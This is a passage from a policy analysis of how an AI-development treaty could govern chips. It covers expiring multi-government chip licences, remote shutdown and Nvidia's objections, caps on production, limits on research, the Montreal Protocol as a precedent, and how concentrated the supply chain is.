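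Better training methods may also make slow links less of an obstacle. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes restricted links in a proposed "pause button" for AI training. But Ansari quotes its warning that the long-term value of such links is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now run on a hundredth of the bandwidth. That reduction is as large as the slowdown the limits are supposed to cause. The draft treaties would ban further research into decentralised training, but they couldn't withdraw methods already published.

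### Licences that run out

A chip could also need a licence that expires unless renewed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, under the name Intel On Demand. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has outlined a version for AI chips that would slow a chip to 1 percent of its speed when its licence lapses. That limit might be too high for a treaty, because 10,000 H100s at that speed would still finish a banned run in 117 days.

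The chip can check its licence without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that an official could deliver the renewal by hand, which would suit military data centres that stay off the internet. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of how to govern AI agents, describes a similar arrangement in which a slow process outside the chip decides how much computing to allow and signs a licence for that amount. A fast process inside the chip counts usage against it. The model also includes a hardware limit that no licence can raise.

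Scher and colleagues mention a licence that needs approval from several governments as an option for countries that worry about others leaving the treaty, but they leave it out of their draft. With the United States and China as the two signatories, it could work like this:

1. The factory writes two public keys permanently into the chip, one for each government. The chip can use a public key to check a signature but not to produce one.
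2. When its allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to both governments.
3. Each government checks its records on the site. If it is satisfied, it signs the random number together with a new allowance.
4. The chip checks both signatures. If both are valid and both contain the number it just generated, it adds the allowance. The fresh number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
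5. If either signature is missing, the chip keeps working until its allowance runs out and then stops.

The protection this gives depends on the size of the allowance. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in thirty days. If licences lasted that long and the United States left the treaty just after a renewal, a site with 10,000 H100s would have enough allowance for 25 banned runs. Preventing even one would require an allowance under 10^20 operations per chip, or about 28 hours of work. For a site with 100,000 chips, the limit would be less than three hours.

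Computers can easily handle frequent licence renewals. If all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count renewed daily, each government would sign about 230 licences a second. But a broken cable or a failure at one signing office could stop legitimate data centres within a day. Longer licences would protect hospitals and banks from these failures, but would also give a government that quits the ban more time to train a forbidden model.

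The remote shutdown in the November text would let either government veto the shutdown of its own chips, whereas two-signature licences would stop the chips unless both governments agreed to keep them running. Only the licences would therefore restrain the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

The drawback is that either government could stop every licensed chip in the world, including those in countries with no say over renewals. One remedy is to require signatures from a majority of a larger group of governments, so that no single government could stop the chips. But then a country with enough allies in the group could leave the treaty and keep its licences.

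According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype that requires approval from several governments, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what happens when a signatory doesn't answer. The keys would also be permanent, so if the council later admitted a third country, chips already in use would have no third key to check. If a mathematical advance broke the signature method, the treaty body would have to replace the hardware.

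### Remote shutdown and Nvidia's objection

A remote shutdown command stops a chip only if it reaches the chip, so an owner can defeat it by disconnecting the chip. A licence still works in that case, because the chip stops when an expected message fails to arrive. Remote shutdown therefore works best as an addition to licences or to inspectors on site.

Some designs would make the shutdown permanent. A sealed enclosure could blow microscopic fuses inside the chip if it detected someone trying to break in. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

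Barnett and colleagues list kill switches installed at the data centre among the controls that are technically ready. These would be outside the chips, so the chip designer wouldn't have to build anything, but inspectors would have to make sure that the owner didn't bypass them.

Nvidia began arguing publicly against kill switches in August 2025, shortly after China's cybersecurity regulator questioned it about backdoors. In a blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in way for outsiders to disable a chip is a permanent flaw that the customer can't control, and that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s with built-in access for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government gave up the plan. Reber also warned that such features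 would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to use.

His security argument is strongest against a single shutdown command controlled by one key. Anyone who stole that key, or found a flaw in the circuit that carries out the command, could turn off data centres around the world at once, and Nvidia couldn't repair a flaw in the silicon with a software update.

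The argument is weaker against licences. A thief with the signing keys could let chips run when they shouldn't, but couldn't shut them down. To do that, an attacker would have to block renewals until the allowances ran out, which would give operators some time to respond. If each licence required several signatures, one stolen key wouldn't be enough to forge one.

Customers already depend on a single company's key to some extent. Ansari notes that an H100 checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware when it starts, so someone who stole Nvidia's signing key might already be able to disable chips with a malicious update. A new switch controlled by a government could still do harm, but customers would have to trust Nvidia even without it.

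Supporters of on-chip controls also propose open designs for the security processor, which outsiders could inspect for hidden functions. Ansari adds that the hardware need not be impossible to break. Altering thousands of chips one at a time is too slow even for a government, so tampering need only leave marks that inspectors could find, as a broken seal does in a nuclear plant. The greater danger from governments is a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in the production run.

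The objection to letting foreigners shut down a country's chips remotely is harder to answer with engineering. International nuclear inspectors can report a violation, but they can't turn off a country's reactors from abroad. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist giving this power over their chips to the few states that make them, and considers remote disablement politically speculative even if the technology works.

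Nvidia has changed its position on tracking chips, but not on shutting them down. When it made location software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, it also signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to American adversaries. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls this a notable shift. The compulsory software goes beyond the voluntary monitoring that Reber defended, but it doesn't stop a chip from running.

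### Foster's licensing bill

The United States may consider licences for chips even without a treaty. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it.

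Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's private assurances to Foster covered the Act's tracking measures, which can rely on audits or software. They don't show that his new plan is feasible, because licences that a determined owner couldn't bypass would need new hardware.

An American licensing law would give the treaty a start, since Nvidia and AMD would have to develop the circuits and the government would have to run a signing service. But the law and the treaty would need different keys. If American chips accepted licences from Washington alone, China could not withhold approval from them and would have good reason to reject them for its own data centres. Leaving room for a second key would be easy at the design stage but probably impossible after manufacture. An American law would also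 give foreign customers a stronger reason than location checks do to switch to Huawei, whose chips only a treaty would cover.

### How long would the hardware take?

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and graded each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative", and found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The grades come from published work, not new tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious view.

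| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on links, through network equipment | Ordinary equipment that operators could reconfigure | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Counters that firmware can reach | Requires R&D |
| Licences that the chip enforces | Signed firmware and secure identity on the H100; paid feature locks on Intel processors | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip | Circuit designs on paper | Requires R&D |
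| Limits on links, inside the chip | Fast links within a group, but no enforced boundary | Speculative |
| Approval by several governments | Proposals only | Speculative |

The main estimate of development time comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scher and colleagues cite it for a range of two to five years to develop ideal versions, which could withstand secret attacks by capable governments that would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the report, so they assumed development would still take two to five years. Ansari cites the same report for a range of 18 months to four years. The ranges may differ because the report's estimates depend on the strength of the attacker.

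CNAS expects new chips to need about four more years after development to become sufficiently widespread. If companies had started at the end of 2026, Scher and colleagues' range would put finished designs between 2028 and 2031 and wide use between 2032 and 2035. Ansari's figures would put wide use between 2032 and 2034.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about adding controls to existing chips. They think this could take one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips, because engineers could then go to known sites instead of waiting for owners to replace their hardware. The rest of the treaty would first have to provide the registers and inspections needed for that tracking. The estimate is a judgment, and no trial supports it. Sending out a firmware update would be quicker, but owners could refuse to install it.

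If development were slow, the burden would fall mainly on operators, who would have to put up with inspectors until their chips had acceptable controls. This would be far easier for AI companies with thousands of chips at one site than for small owners scattered across many buildings.

### What rival designers would have to share

If each chip company had its own licensing system, a treaty would need separate inspectors, software and security tests for each one, and cheats would look for chips with the weakest system. A common standard would require agreement among AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Nvidia.

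Chip companies would need one method of counting operations that accounts for number format, so that the same training run gave the same total on a Google TPU and an Nvidia GPU. They would also have to agree on the format of licence requests and replies, the governments' public keys, and the point at which a chip stops. Each company would have to disclose how the chips in its pods connect and at what speed. A limit on a pod's total H100-equivalents would be fairer than a limit on its number of chips, which would treat Nvidia's 72-chip systems and Huawei's much larger CloudMatrix very differently.

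Where the controls sit determines how much of the chip's design the companies would have to reveal. If thousands of security blocks each controlled some essential circuitry, inspectors would need to see much of the layout to be sure that no path bypassed them. If a sealed guarantee processor sat between the chip and the outside world, the companies could share the design of that processor and its connection to the chip, and keep their matrix-multiplying circuits secret. This is a strong commercial reason to prefer the sealed version, even though it may slow the chip.

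AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have already developed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its identity and firmware, and Google helped start a similar project, OpenTitan. Ansari reports that proposals for the guarantee processor recommend both designs because anyone can examine them. The designs would still need metering, licence checks and much stronger protection against physical attack.

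Google and Amazon would need closer supervision than AMD. An AMD customer that wanted to cheat would usually have to defeat hardware it didn't design. Google and Amazon are the main users of their own chips and also write the firmware, so they would have a reason to bypass restrictions they had built themselves. The treaty body would want someone else to make or test the security processor and to hold the key that signs its firmware.

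Huawei would be the hardest to include. American law restricts what technology companies may share with it, so Nvidia and AMD would need permission from the Commerce Department to work with it on anything beyond published designs. Huawei would worry that American engineers who studied its chips would find weaknesses their government could use. An open standard would let engineers in both countries examine the same published design, and each country could make the processor in its own factory. But each side would still have to take finished chips from the other's production lines and check that they matched the design, and Barnett and colleagues say there is not yet a working prototype of such a test.

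## Would companies have to make fewer chips and stop improving them?

Chips with built-in controls could replace older ones only if governments still let companies design and make AI chips. Each treaty draft would restrict research into better AI chips and stop production at factories that monitors can't watch. The November 2025 text would also let the treaty's council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues also discuss ending AI chip production altogether, but only as a fallback.

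### A halt, a cap or a ban

| Measure | Where it appears | What would stop | What would let production resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Article VI of both drafts | AI chip production at any factory without adequate monitoring | The treaty body declares the monitoring acceptable |
| Annual cap | Article VI of the November draft | Production above a yearly limit | A new year, or a higher limit |
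| Ban on new AI chips | Neither draft's articles | All AI chip production | A change to the treaty |

Article V gives states 120 days to move existing clusters into monitored sites, but Article VI gives factories no grace period. Read literally, Article VI would stop AI chip production on the day the treaty took effect, except at factories where monitors were already working. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of nearly 19,000 chips a day from American companies, a 120-day halt would reduce output by about 2.3 million B300-equivalents.

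A halt in one country could also stop production in another. If SK Hynix's memory factories in South Korea had to wait for monitors, packaging lines in Taiwan would soon run out of HBM, even if inspectors were in place there. Factories could keep making phone chips on the same machines. But Article VI also covers factories "potentially producing" AI chips, so monitors would stay after a company gave up AI work until it converted the factory under the treaty body's oversight.

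Under the annual cap, companies could still replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Article VI sets no number and no method for dividing the total among countries or companies. The council acts by consensus, so there would be no cap unless both the United States and China agreed to one.

The article also does not specify whether the cap would apply to chips or computing capacity. If it counted chips, Nvidia would have a reason to put as much computing capacity as possible into each one. Physical limits on production have already had a similar effect. In March 2026, when rules on sales to China were uncertain, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the older H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). A cap in H100-equivalents would avoid this problem, though companies could still add features that the measure doesn't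 cover.

### Why the drafts would keep factories open

Scher and colleagues want to keep the benefits of today's AI and also give states a reason to join. Only members could own and make AI chips without provoking a response from the others, and this would be a much weaker incentive if nobody could make new chips.

Even a ban on making AI chips would require inspectors, who would have to check that factories making phone chips weren't secretly making AI chips and that closed factories stayed closed. But if nobody makes AI chips, no new ones can go missing, which is why Scher and colleagues would turn to a ban if they couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling.

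The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that stopping chip production would be simple, but it also gives another reason to continue. Inspectors need physical access to today's chips to verify how they are used, but companies could design new chips secure enough to be checked remotely. If production ended before those chips existed, only the chips that are hardest to monitor would be left.

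A ban would also lengthen breakout time, the time a state that abandons the treaty would need to build a forbidden system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. Ending production alone would be a much smaller step, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. They don't think the extra time is clearly worth shutting off all AI chips, because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use. Someone who doubted that inspections would work would have good reason to choose the ban.

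### What a cap would do to the number of chips

If output and working life stay the same for long enough, the number of chips in use settles at a steady level:

stock = yearly output × working life

If chips last five years, companies would have to make four million H100-equivalents a year to hold the world's stock at 20 million. These would replace chips that wore out or became too old to be worth running.

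Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, so twenty million is a reasonable round number for the present stock. But this count will soon be out of date. CNAS reports that the computing capacity of new AI chips is growing more than threefold a year. If that continued, each year's new chips would have twice the capacity of all previous years' chips combined, and a treaty that began a year later would have to deal with three times as much capacity.

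A cap of four million would cut production by about three-quarters, just to keep the stock of chips from growing. The Institute for Progress's estimate of American companies' output in 2026 comes to about 17 million H100-equivalents, if a B300 counts as two and a half H100s.

The chips' working life is the least certain number in the calculation. Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years, and large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of servers over about five or six years in their accounts. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, but they have less reason to do so during a shortage. CNAS notes that Meta plans to keep some older data centres longer because it can't get enough new servers. Renting an H100, which Nvidia sold widely from 2023, cost more in early 2026 than it had several years before.

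A treaty that limited supply and stopped companies from improving their chips would give owners even more reason to keep old ones. If chips lasted ten years instead of five, a cap of four million a year would eventually allow a stock of 40 million, twice the intended number. The council could prevent this by capping the stock itself. Data centres could then buy new chips only after the treaty body had certified the destruction of old chips of equal capacity. Article V would require the treaty body to certify destruction anyway.

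### How little a cap would slow a breakout

If 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days, one million could do 10^27, a thousand times the limit, in the same time. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so 10^27 is only an example.

China alone may have enough chips for such a run. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI's researchers attributed 1.12 million chips to China without naming their owners, and Chinese companies could also hold some of the chips with known owners. A run across a million chips would take longer than their combined speed implies, because the largest data centres hold only hundreds of thousands of chips and connections between sites are slower. It might still take only weeks, whereas building a new chip industry would take years.

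The table shows how long all the world's chips would take to perform 10^27 operations under different production limits. It assumes the stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents, chips last five years, and their ages are evenly spread, so four million retire each year.

| Yearly output, in H100-equivalents | Stock after 1 year, and time to 10^27 | Stock after 3 years, and time to 10^27 | Stock after 5 years, and time to 10^27 |
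|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million (no cap) | 33 million, 8.5 hours | 59 million, 4.8 hours | 85 million, 3.3 hours |
| 4 million | 20 million, 14 hours | 20 million, 14 hours | 20 million, 14 hours |
| 2 million | 18 million, 16 hours | 14 million, 20 hours | 10 million, 28 hours |
| None | 16 million, 18 hours | 8 million, 35 hours | None left |

No government would control all these chips, and no single training run could use them all, so the breakout times are useful only for comparison. If the cap were halved from four million to two million, the breakout time would take five years to double, from 14 hours to 28. Even a ban would add less than a day to the breakout time after three years.

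The actual effect of a ban would be even slower, because chips' ages are not evenly spread. If output had tripled every year before the ban, two-thirds of the chips would be less than a year old when it started, and nearly nine-tenths of all the chips would still be running three years later.

If the world had only about 32,000 H100s, a training run of 10^27 operations would take a year. If each chip lasted five years, companies could make about 6,400 a year to maintain that stock, which is less than American companies make in a day. A cap low enough to give governments a year's warning would therefore effectively ban AI chip production.

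An obvious objection to the cap is that if inspectors can make sure 20 million chips do only permitted work, they could probably supervise 40 million, and if they can't, 20 million is already far too many. Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection, that leaving chips in existence makes breakout time too short, and reply that strong verification and governments willing to enforce the treaty would be enough. This reply supports inspections but doesn't show that a cap would add much to them.

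The best argument for the cap is that without it, the stock in the table would more than quadruple in five years. Inspectors would have more sites to watch, and a state that left could do more with its share before other countries responded. The cap would matter most if a departing state refused to comply with Article XV, which requires it to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

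A cap would also limit how fast such a state could replace lost chips. Article XII lets other members disable or destroy AI hardware as a last resort. If they did, a state with factories making four million H100-equivalents a year could make about 330,000 in a month, which could perform 10^27 operations in about five weeks.

Article VI's stated aim is to prevent excess production *capacity*, but it would cap the number of chips that companies make. A factory built to make 17 million chips a year but limited to four million would keep its machines, and its government could order full production on the day it left the agreement. The rule requiring the council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment would stop the factory from expanding. To reduce existing capacity, the council would have to make companies dismantle some production lines or convert them to other chips.

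### Where a quota would be easiest to enforce

Al Ramiah and colleagues also include production quotas, alongside export controls and licences, in their plan for a "pause button" on AI training. Their plan adds little independent support for quotas, because it takes most of its mechanisms from an earlier list by MIRI researchers. But they describe the hardware changes in that list as the parts least ready for use, and quotas don't require hardware changes.

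They also compare a quota to a tax. Governments would set the limit in advance, as a tax code sets rates. Authorities would stop excess production before it happened, as employers withhold tax from wages. Auditors would later check the companies' records for cheating.

HBM would be a practical place to apply the limit. CNAS wants the United States to allow HBM exports only to approved chip designers, because only a handful of companies have a legitimate use for raw HBM. A treaty body could use the same list and give each approved buyer a yearly allowance. A cap of four million H200s, each with about the computing speed of an H100, would require 24 million stacks of HBM from three main suppliers. The allowance would have to be set in gigabytes, because each generation of AI chips carries more memory than the last.

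### A cap in the middle of a shortage

AI companies already can't get as many chips as they want. CNAS found that during 2026 chip production replaced electricity as the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's most advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. By then TSMC was running its three-nanometre lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance.

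Companies can't end the shortage quickly because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because they had lost money on earlier expansions and feared that AI demand would disappear. They are now investing far more, but TSMC has already sold its two-nanometre capacity through 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

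For now, a shortage of factories limits chip production more than any treaty does. If the council set the cap at 2026 output, it would barely reduce production until new factories opened. An early agreement would be much cheaper than a late one, because companies could cancel factories they hadn't started, whereas a cap agreed in 2029 would leave finished ones idle.

A cap of four million, by contrast, would push prices far higher in today's market, and AI companies would outbid everyone else. CNAS already worries that researchers and academics can't afford computing power, and wants Congress to subsidise their access. Under such a cap, the council might have to reserve part of the supply for hospitals and universities.

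But the treaty would also reduce demand. AI companies buy chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and the treaty would ban the largest training runs and much of the research. Customers would still want to use existing models, perhaps more than they do now, so it is hard to know whether four million chips a year would be too few or too many. For TSMC, a sudden fall in orders may be the greater danger. Its chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

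A cap on AI chips would probably help makers of phones and personal computers by relieving much of the memory shortage. HBM uses three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to CNAS, so each gigabyte of HBM that factories didn't make would free enough capacity for three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. Prices for some types of memory rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13 percent and the PC market by 11 percent in 2026.

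### What research would the treaty restrict?

Article VIII of both drafts covers "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A division of the treaty body would sort all restricted research into two classes. The November text calls them "controlled" and "prohibited", while the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the stricter class "banned".

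A chipmaker could continue controlled work if the government monitored it and gave the treaty body access to it. The company would have to stop prohibited work, and nobody could fund, publish or teach that work or supply tools for it. Neither draft says which class a new Nvidia chip would fall into, and the treaty body could change the boundary between the classes later.

Scher and colleagues would restrict chip research because better chips are easier to hide. If new chips did four times as much work for the same electricity, a site drawing just under 10 megawatts, the level satellites can reliably detect, could reach the banned 10^24 operations in seven hours instead of 28.

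Scher and colleagues also want to preserve the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, because a simpler manufacturing method would let other companies and countries make chips undetected. They add that the treaty body might eventually have to restrict research into consumer hardware if gaming cards became good enough at training AI.

They expect the restrictions to have little effect outside AI. The November text says it restricts only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, a condition missing from the book's version. But its two lines on chips are as broad as the book's and set no minimum size of improvement, so a change that made an AI chip one percent more efficient would count.

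### The end of the yearly upgrade

Nvidia now releases a new or improved data-centre chip about once a year. If the treaty body prohibited faster designs, Nvidia could probably keep making chips already in production, because Article VIII restricts research and design work. A finished design that was not yet in production would be harder to classify. The treaty would need a cut-off date, and companies would hurry to finish designs before it.

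After that, chip companies would have to compete on price, reliability and service. Customers would lose the improvements they are used to. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys rises about 30 percent a year, or nearly fourfold over five years. Data centres would also use more electricity than they otherwise would, because their chips would stop becoming more efficient.

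The restrictions could also affect Nvidia's software engineers, because software can make an existing chip do the same AI work in fewer operations or less time. The book's draft restricts any improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI, so it would cover these software improvements. The November text focuses on methods that make training much cheaper, and would probably let Nvidia keep making existing models run faster.

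Article IX of the November text lets the treaty body check compliance by placing auditors from the United States and China in high-risk organisations, including those whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Nvidia's chip design teams could easily fit that description, so Chinese auditors might work inside Nvidia and American ones inside Huawei. The book's draft would send the agency's own auditors instead, which both companies would probably find easier to accept.

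A long ban could also make research hard to restart. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty to last for decades if necessary, and engineers who spent that time in other work would lose skills that are difficult to write down. Controlled research would preserve some of those skills. For people who lost their jobs, Scher and colleagues point to a programme that began in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, mainly so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. Chip engineers would have many more civilian employers than those scientists had.

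### Phone chips and safer AI chips

The rule on fabrication is much harder to confine to AI than the rule on chip design. TSMC uses the same advanced processes for phone chips and AI chips. A finer process that saves battery life in a phone would also make an AI chip more efficient, and better ways of making ordinary memory can improve HBM, which is made by stacking the same kind of memory. If the treaty body prohibited all "AI-relevant" advances, it could stop progress in phones, laptops and cars. If it exempted research meant for phones, TSMC could develop almost everything needed for a better AI chip.

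One compromise would be to allow general fabrication research under controls but forbid using the results to make AI chips. TSMC could then make phone processors on its newest process, which would protect consumers, while AI chips stayed on an older one. Monitors could enforce the rule because they would already be in the factories checking which wafers held AI chips. But a state that left the treaty would have the better process ready to use, which would shorten its breakout time.

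Work on on-chip controls would need a similar exception. Article VII asks the treaty body to lead research into better ways of verifying what chips do, and requires states to support that research. A tamper-resistant meter doesn't make a chip faster, so Article VIII shouldn't forbid adding one. But designers normally add security features in new generations that are also faster. The treaty body could approve a new design if it did no more operations per second, in total or per watt, than the chip it replaced. Its staff would have to test samples to enforce this.

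Customers would have little reason to buy a chip that did the same work as their old ones under tighter control. Governments would probably have to require them to switch, or allow fewer inspections at sites that did.

A strict cap would further slow the replacement of old chips with controlled ones. With a stock of 20 million and a cap of four million a year, replacing all the old chips would take five years. After three years, controlled chips would make up 60 percent of the stock, but with a cap of two million a year they would make up only 43 percent. A ban on new chips would prevent the replacement, leaving inspectors to rely on controls added to existing hardware. So a government that wants chips with built-in limits has a reason to oppose a very low cap, at least until the old chips are gone.

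### What the ozone treaty suggests

Governments have used quotas to phase out an industrial product before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Scher and colleagues mention the protocol only as a treaty that led Congress to change American law, but its quotas are a useful model for a cap on chips.

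The Protocol limited each country's production and consumption to a percentage of its 1986 level. It weighted each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy, much as the drafts convert every chip into H100-equivalents. The first schedule required a 50 percent cut by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it as the science and the substitutes improved, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

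Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States divided its CFC quota among companies according to their past production and imports, and let them trade their shares. If governments did the same for chips, Nvidia would receive most of the American quota and newer companies such as Cerebras very little. China would object to any baseline from the years when American export controls were holding back Huawei. The Protocol dealt with a similar complaint by giving developing countries that used few CFCs ten extra years. Washington would find it much harder to accept a chip treaty that gave China extra years of growth.

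Substitutes made the CFC phase-out easier. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support it and sold replacement chemicals. Nvidia would have nothing similar to sell, because a replacement that did AI work as well as an AI chip would fall under the same cap. TSMC and the memory makers would be in a better position, since phone and computer companies would buy at least some of the capacity that AI chips no longer used.

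The Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions for years after its bans took effect. Manufacturers could use CFCs in asthma inhalers for more than a decade after 1996, and American farmers got exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, for about ten years after its 2005 deadline. The Protocol also didn't count chemicals that factories used up in making other products. A chip cap would attract many more exemption requests, because companies in almost every industry could describe their AI as essential. The November text would allow growth for "approved applications" but doesn't specify who could apply or what they would have to prove.

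The Protocol also worked slowly because CFCs kept leaking for decades from refrigerators and foam that companies had already sold. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover only around the middle of this century. Old AI chips are easier to deal with because they wear out sooner and most are in a limited number of data centres.

Cheating on a chip quota would be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They did this by measuring the air at distant monitoring stations, without needing production records. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. An unrecorded chip releases nothing that a distant station could measure, so inspectors would have to catch the cheating at the factory or find the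 data centre where the chips ended up.

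## Could anyone make AI chips outside the monitored factories?

Quotas, chip counts and delivery rules all depend on inspectors knowing about every factory that makes AI chips. The notes to both drafts argue that this is realistic, because the supply chain is so specialised that it would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". Scher and colleagues add a caveat, missing from the book's version, that China has its own emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

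### How concentrated is the supply chain?

The drafts support their claim with market figures from 2025, most of which had barely changed a year later. CNAS put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent in May 2026, the same as in the drafts. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together make 97 percent of HBM wafers. ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines. It also dominates the market for immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through a layer of water. Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that ASML has 98.7 percent of that market.

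The drafts' claim that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips is more doubtful. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's providing much of the rest. Google designs its chips with Broadcom's help, and CNAS reports that analysts expected it to make about three million in 2026. They had forecast four million, but TSMC reportedly couldn't package that many. Competition among designers does little to weaken the drafts' argument, because Google, Amazon and AMD depend on the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia.

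| Step | Drafts' notes, 2025 | Position in 2026 | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia designs the vast majority | Nvidia has about 60% of capacity, Google and Amazon much of the rest | Huawei |
| Advanced foundry | TSMC makes about 90%, with two or three plants running the main process | TSMC makes about 90%, now partly in Arizona | SMIC |
| HBM | Two or three companies dominate | Three companies make 97% of wafers | CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory |
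| Packaging | No figure | Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's CoWoS process | Huawei's Chinese packaging suppliers |
| EUV machines | ASML alone | ASML alone | A Chinese prototype that has made no working chips |

There are now more plants to watch, though the companies are the same. The drafts count two or three plants for the five-nanometre process, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's newest TPUs use three-nanometre lines. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes four-nanometre chips, and the company plans five more plants there. Elon Musk also wants to build chip factories. Inspectors could still cover all these sites, and companies could hardly hide projects this large.

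Market shares are a poor guide to the remaining risk. If companies outside the three big suppliers make three percent of the world's HBM, that could still be enough for hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year. All the main exceptions in the table are Chinese.

### What would the toolmakers owe?

A chip factory needs other machines besides ASML's scanners. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply many of the machines that lay thin films on the wafer and etch patterns into them. Article II of the November text counts all these machines as "AI chip manufacturing equipment" if they are used to make AI chips.

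| Buyer | Equipment for AI chips | Equipment for other advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| In a member state | Case-by-case approval, by American and Chinese consensus in the November text | No restriction under Article VI |
| Outside the treaty | Presumption of denial | Needs the treaty body's authorisation |

The rule on AI equipment also covers sales within a single country. If Applied Materials, in California, wanted to sell Micron an etching machine for an HBM line in Idaho, the November text would require China's consent. Tokyo Electron would need consent from both the United States and China to supply a factory in Japan. Article VI sets no deadline for these decisions, and a new factory needs machines from many suppliers, so a delay over one type of machine could hold up the whole project.

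The drafts don't cover servicing. Article VI restricts the sale and transfer of equipment but doesn't mention repairs, spare parts or software updates. Feith says Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell components and servicing to China's chipmakers. AI Frontiers wants Washington to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing any of its lithography machines in China, so that they become less useful over time. A treaty would have the same reason to control servicing, because a toolmaker has no other way to affect machines it has already sold.

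The effect would be slow because factories can stockpile parts and spare machines. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to keep producing HBM through 2026 or 2027. A country planning to leave the treaty could stockpile too. Article XV would make that country surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, and the engineers who know how to do that safely work mainly for the toolmakers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. If the treaty relied on such a function, the Dutch government could switch off other countries' factories, which raises the same objection as remote shutdown for AI chips.

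Toolmakers could help most by opening their sales records and their records of where engineers go to service machines. The drafts ask for chip distributors' sales records but don't specifically mention toolmakers' records. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Inspectors could visit every one of those machines, but not every AI chip. A machine missing from its factory would be one of the clearest signs of a secret production line.

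### What export controls already require

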